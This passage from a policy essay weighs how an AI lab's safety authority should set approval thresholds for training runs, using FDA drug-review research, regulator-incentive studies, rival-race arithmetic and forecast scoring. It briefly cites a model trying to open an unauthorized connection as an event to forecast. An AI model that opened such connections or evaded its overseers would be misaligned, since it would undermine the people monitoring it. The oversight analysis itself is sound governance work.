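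Peltzman also concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well as the FDA's reviews, but his own figures leave some doubt. Using American Medical Association evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as unproven or poor value, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share fell by about half, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers and experts gave to attempts to measure whether the FDA approved too much or too little.

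By convention, the FDA allows a drug that does nothing at most a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. More recently, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit for each disease that would minimize the total harm to patients from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The limit was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the usual standard far too strict, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes it too lax.

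The earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), shows how the calculation works. It uses American data on deaths and disability to rate the harm from each disease on a scale where death counts as 1. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of a useless drug score 0.07 for every disease, so a dying patient loses little by trying one. The usual approval standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study and too lax for the other 5.

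These results depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs tested work. If only one in ten did, the same formula would put the best limit for pancreatic cancer at about 4% instead of 28%. A safety authority has a harder problem, because nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous or how to put the possible harms on a common scale. But it can apply the principle that the standard of proof should depend on what people lose by waiting. If two models carry the same risk, one that might find treatments for a deadly disease deserves a different threshold from one that writes advertisements.

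The harm from waiting can also change suddenly. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. For ordinary times, there is less evidence. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* notes that little of it shows whether the FDA is too slow or too fast, partly because the costs and benefits of speed are hard to measure. According to a 2026 post on a statistics blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, the first method the FDA's new guidance proposes for designing Bayesian trials still starts from the chance of approving a drug that does not work.

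### Why other safety bodies object too little

Blame does not always make safety bodies too cautious. NASA's safety staff were silent during *Columbia*'s last flight, and Japan's nuclear regulator let operators postpone protection against a tsunami. These cases are a biased sample, because governments hold inquiries into disasters but hardly ever into unnecessary refusals, yet they show that other pressures can outweigh the fear of blame.

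Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models regulators who want to do a good job but also want to look competent. The company they regulate knows better than anyone when they have made a mistake. It complains in public if a decision was wrongly tough and keeps quiet if it was wrongly generous. Less able regulators therefore make too many generous decisions.

She tested this on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When a company's costs fall, the commission should review its prices, which the company would rather avoid. Commissions whose members served longer terms, and so presumably worried less about their next job, opened more reviews when costs fell. An extra year in office was associated with savings of around $20 a year for the average household. The opposite would have happened if long terms had mainly made commissioners easier to bribe. Regulating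 electricity prices is very different from overseeing AI safety, but the result supports giving a safety board long terms.

On this account, whether a regulator blocks too much or too little depends largely on who can notice its mistakes and complain about them. Patients harmed by an approved drug have doctors, lawyers and newspapers to speak for them, while patients who would have benefited from a rejected drug usually do not know it. In a joint lab, management would know exactly how long each refusal delayed its work, and the council would listen to its complaints. The people whom an approved model might harm would not know they were at risk. A safety authority in such a lab would therefore probably object too little in normal times, like the utility commissions. After a serious accident, it might become as cautious as critics say the FDA is.

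Whether a safety body stops too much also depends on what happens when it does nothing. A drug stays off the market until the FDA acts, but a training run already under way continues until somebody stops it. An authority that avoids hard decisions will therefore be too strict at checkpoints, where work waits for its approval, and too slow to issue stop orders. The default doesn't fully explain how safety bodies behave, since NASA's safety office had to sign before each shuttle launch and signed anyway.

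Requiring approval from more bodies lets fewer dangerous models through but blocks more safe ones. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended the theory of redundancy in organizations to cover both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Suppose an internal authority and an outside regulator each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones, independently of each other. If both must approve, 1% of dangerous models pass and 19% of safe ones are refused.

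### When a rival may get there first

Delaying an AI model might make other AI models more dangerous if a less careful developer overtakes the joint lab in the meantime. Drug delays do not usually have this effect on other drugs. The threshold model can include the added danger as part of the harm from delay.

Suppose a delay raises the chance that a rival gets ahead by 10 percentage points, and a leading rival is 5 points more likely than the joint lab to cause the loss of 100. This adds 0.5 to the cost of delay and raises the threshold for blocking a run from 1% to 1.5%. If the two figures are 50 and 20 points instead, the cost of delay rises by 10 and the threshold rises to 11%. A frightening estimate of a rival's progress can therefore loosen the standard as much as the manager's bias in the table does.

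The argument is sound, but it depends on accurate estimates, which is another reason to have people outside the development teams track rivals, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The board should see how accurate the same source's earlier estimates were. It should also ask whether the run would keep the lab ahead, since a delay that doesn't change who leads doesn't add to the risk from rivals.

A worldwide monopoly, as in the MAGIC proposal, would remove this disadvantage as long as nobody built a secret competitor. The threshold would go back to 1%, and the lab could pause for long periods. But a monopoly would also make overcaution harder to detect, because there would be no other lab to compare it with. Peltzman, by contrast, could point to drugs that British patients had and Americans did not.

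### Remedies and how to misuse them

The simplest remedy is more staff, which does not weaken the safety body. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA employees. This is a correlation, but it suggests that part of the delay comes from a shortage of people rather than from fear.

Deadlines are riskier. Congress introduced them for drug reviews in 1992, together with fees that paid for more staff. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study by Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker of approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. The study found that drugs approved shortly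 before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disagreed and, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, prepared a rebuttal.

In a joint lab, management could exploit a review deadline by submitting a huge file late or several models at once. The review period should start only when the file is complete, and a missed deadline should lead to extra reviewers or a report to the council, but never to automatic approval.

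If the authority had to publish, with each refusal, an estimate of who would lose from a month's delay and how much, it would have to consider people it never meets. The danger is that the lab can state its own losses to the nearest dollar, while the risk of a catastrophe is a rough guess, and people tend to give the exact number more weight. The authority should give a range for both, and an approval should state the risk it accepts. Nobody should be able to overturn a refusal merely because the estimate of losses from delay was poor.

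Reviewing refusals as well as approvals is easier for AI than for drugs, because a refused model still exists. A year after the decisions, outside experts could test a random sample of refused and approved models in isolation, without knowing which were which. If nearly all the refused models proved harmless, the authority's standards would need review, although even a low risk can justify a refusal when the possible loss is large enough. If the lab reviewed only refusals, management would in effect get a second appeal, and the authority would learn to favor approval.

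Scoring the authority's forecasts would show whether it exaggerates. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the authority warns of a 20% chance of trouble and nothing happens, its penalty is 0.04. If it gives a 1% chance and trouble comes, the penalty is 0.98. Honest warnings that do not come true therefore add little to its penalty, but a hostile government could still quote a few of them as proof that the authority is alarmist, so the lab should publish only scores over many forecasts.

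Catastrophes are too rare to score this way. Even if each of 100 approved runs had a 1% chance of disaster, there would be a 37% chance that no disaster occurred. The authority should forecast more common events, such as whether a model will try to open an unauthorized connection during its first three months of internal use.

The remedy most open to abuse is a two-sided mandate, which requires the authority both to prevent accidents and to avoid unnecessary delay. Heimann's *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* compares how NASA and the FDA handled similar demands. The mandate is fair in principle because society cares about both errors. But governments could cite the second duty against any refusal they disliked, or treat a string of refusals as neglect of that duty and dismiss the members responsible. The recent changes to the US nuclear regulator's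 mission show how easily a government can shift the balance between the two duties.

A joint lab could get most of the benefit by dividing the judgement between its council and its safety authority. The council would weigh the disadvantages of delay and decide in advance how much risk to accept for each type of activity. The safety authority would decide only whether a model was within the limit. Any increase in the limit should apply only to models whose training had not yet begun, so that the council could not raise it for one model it wanted.
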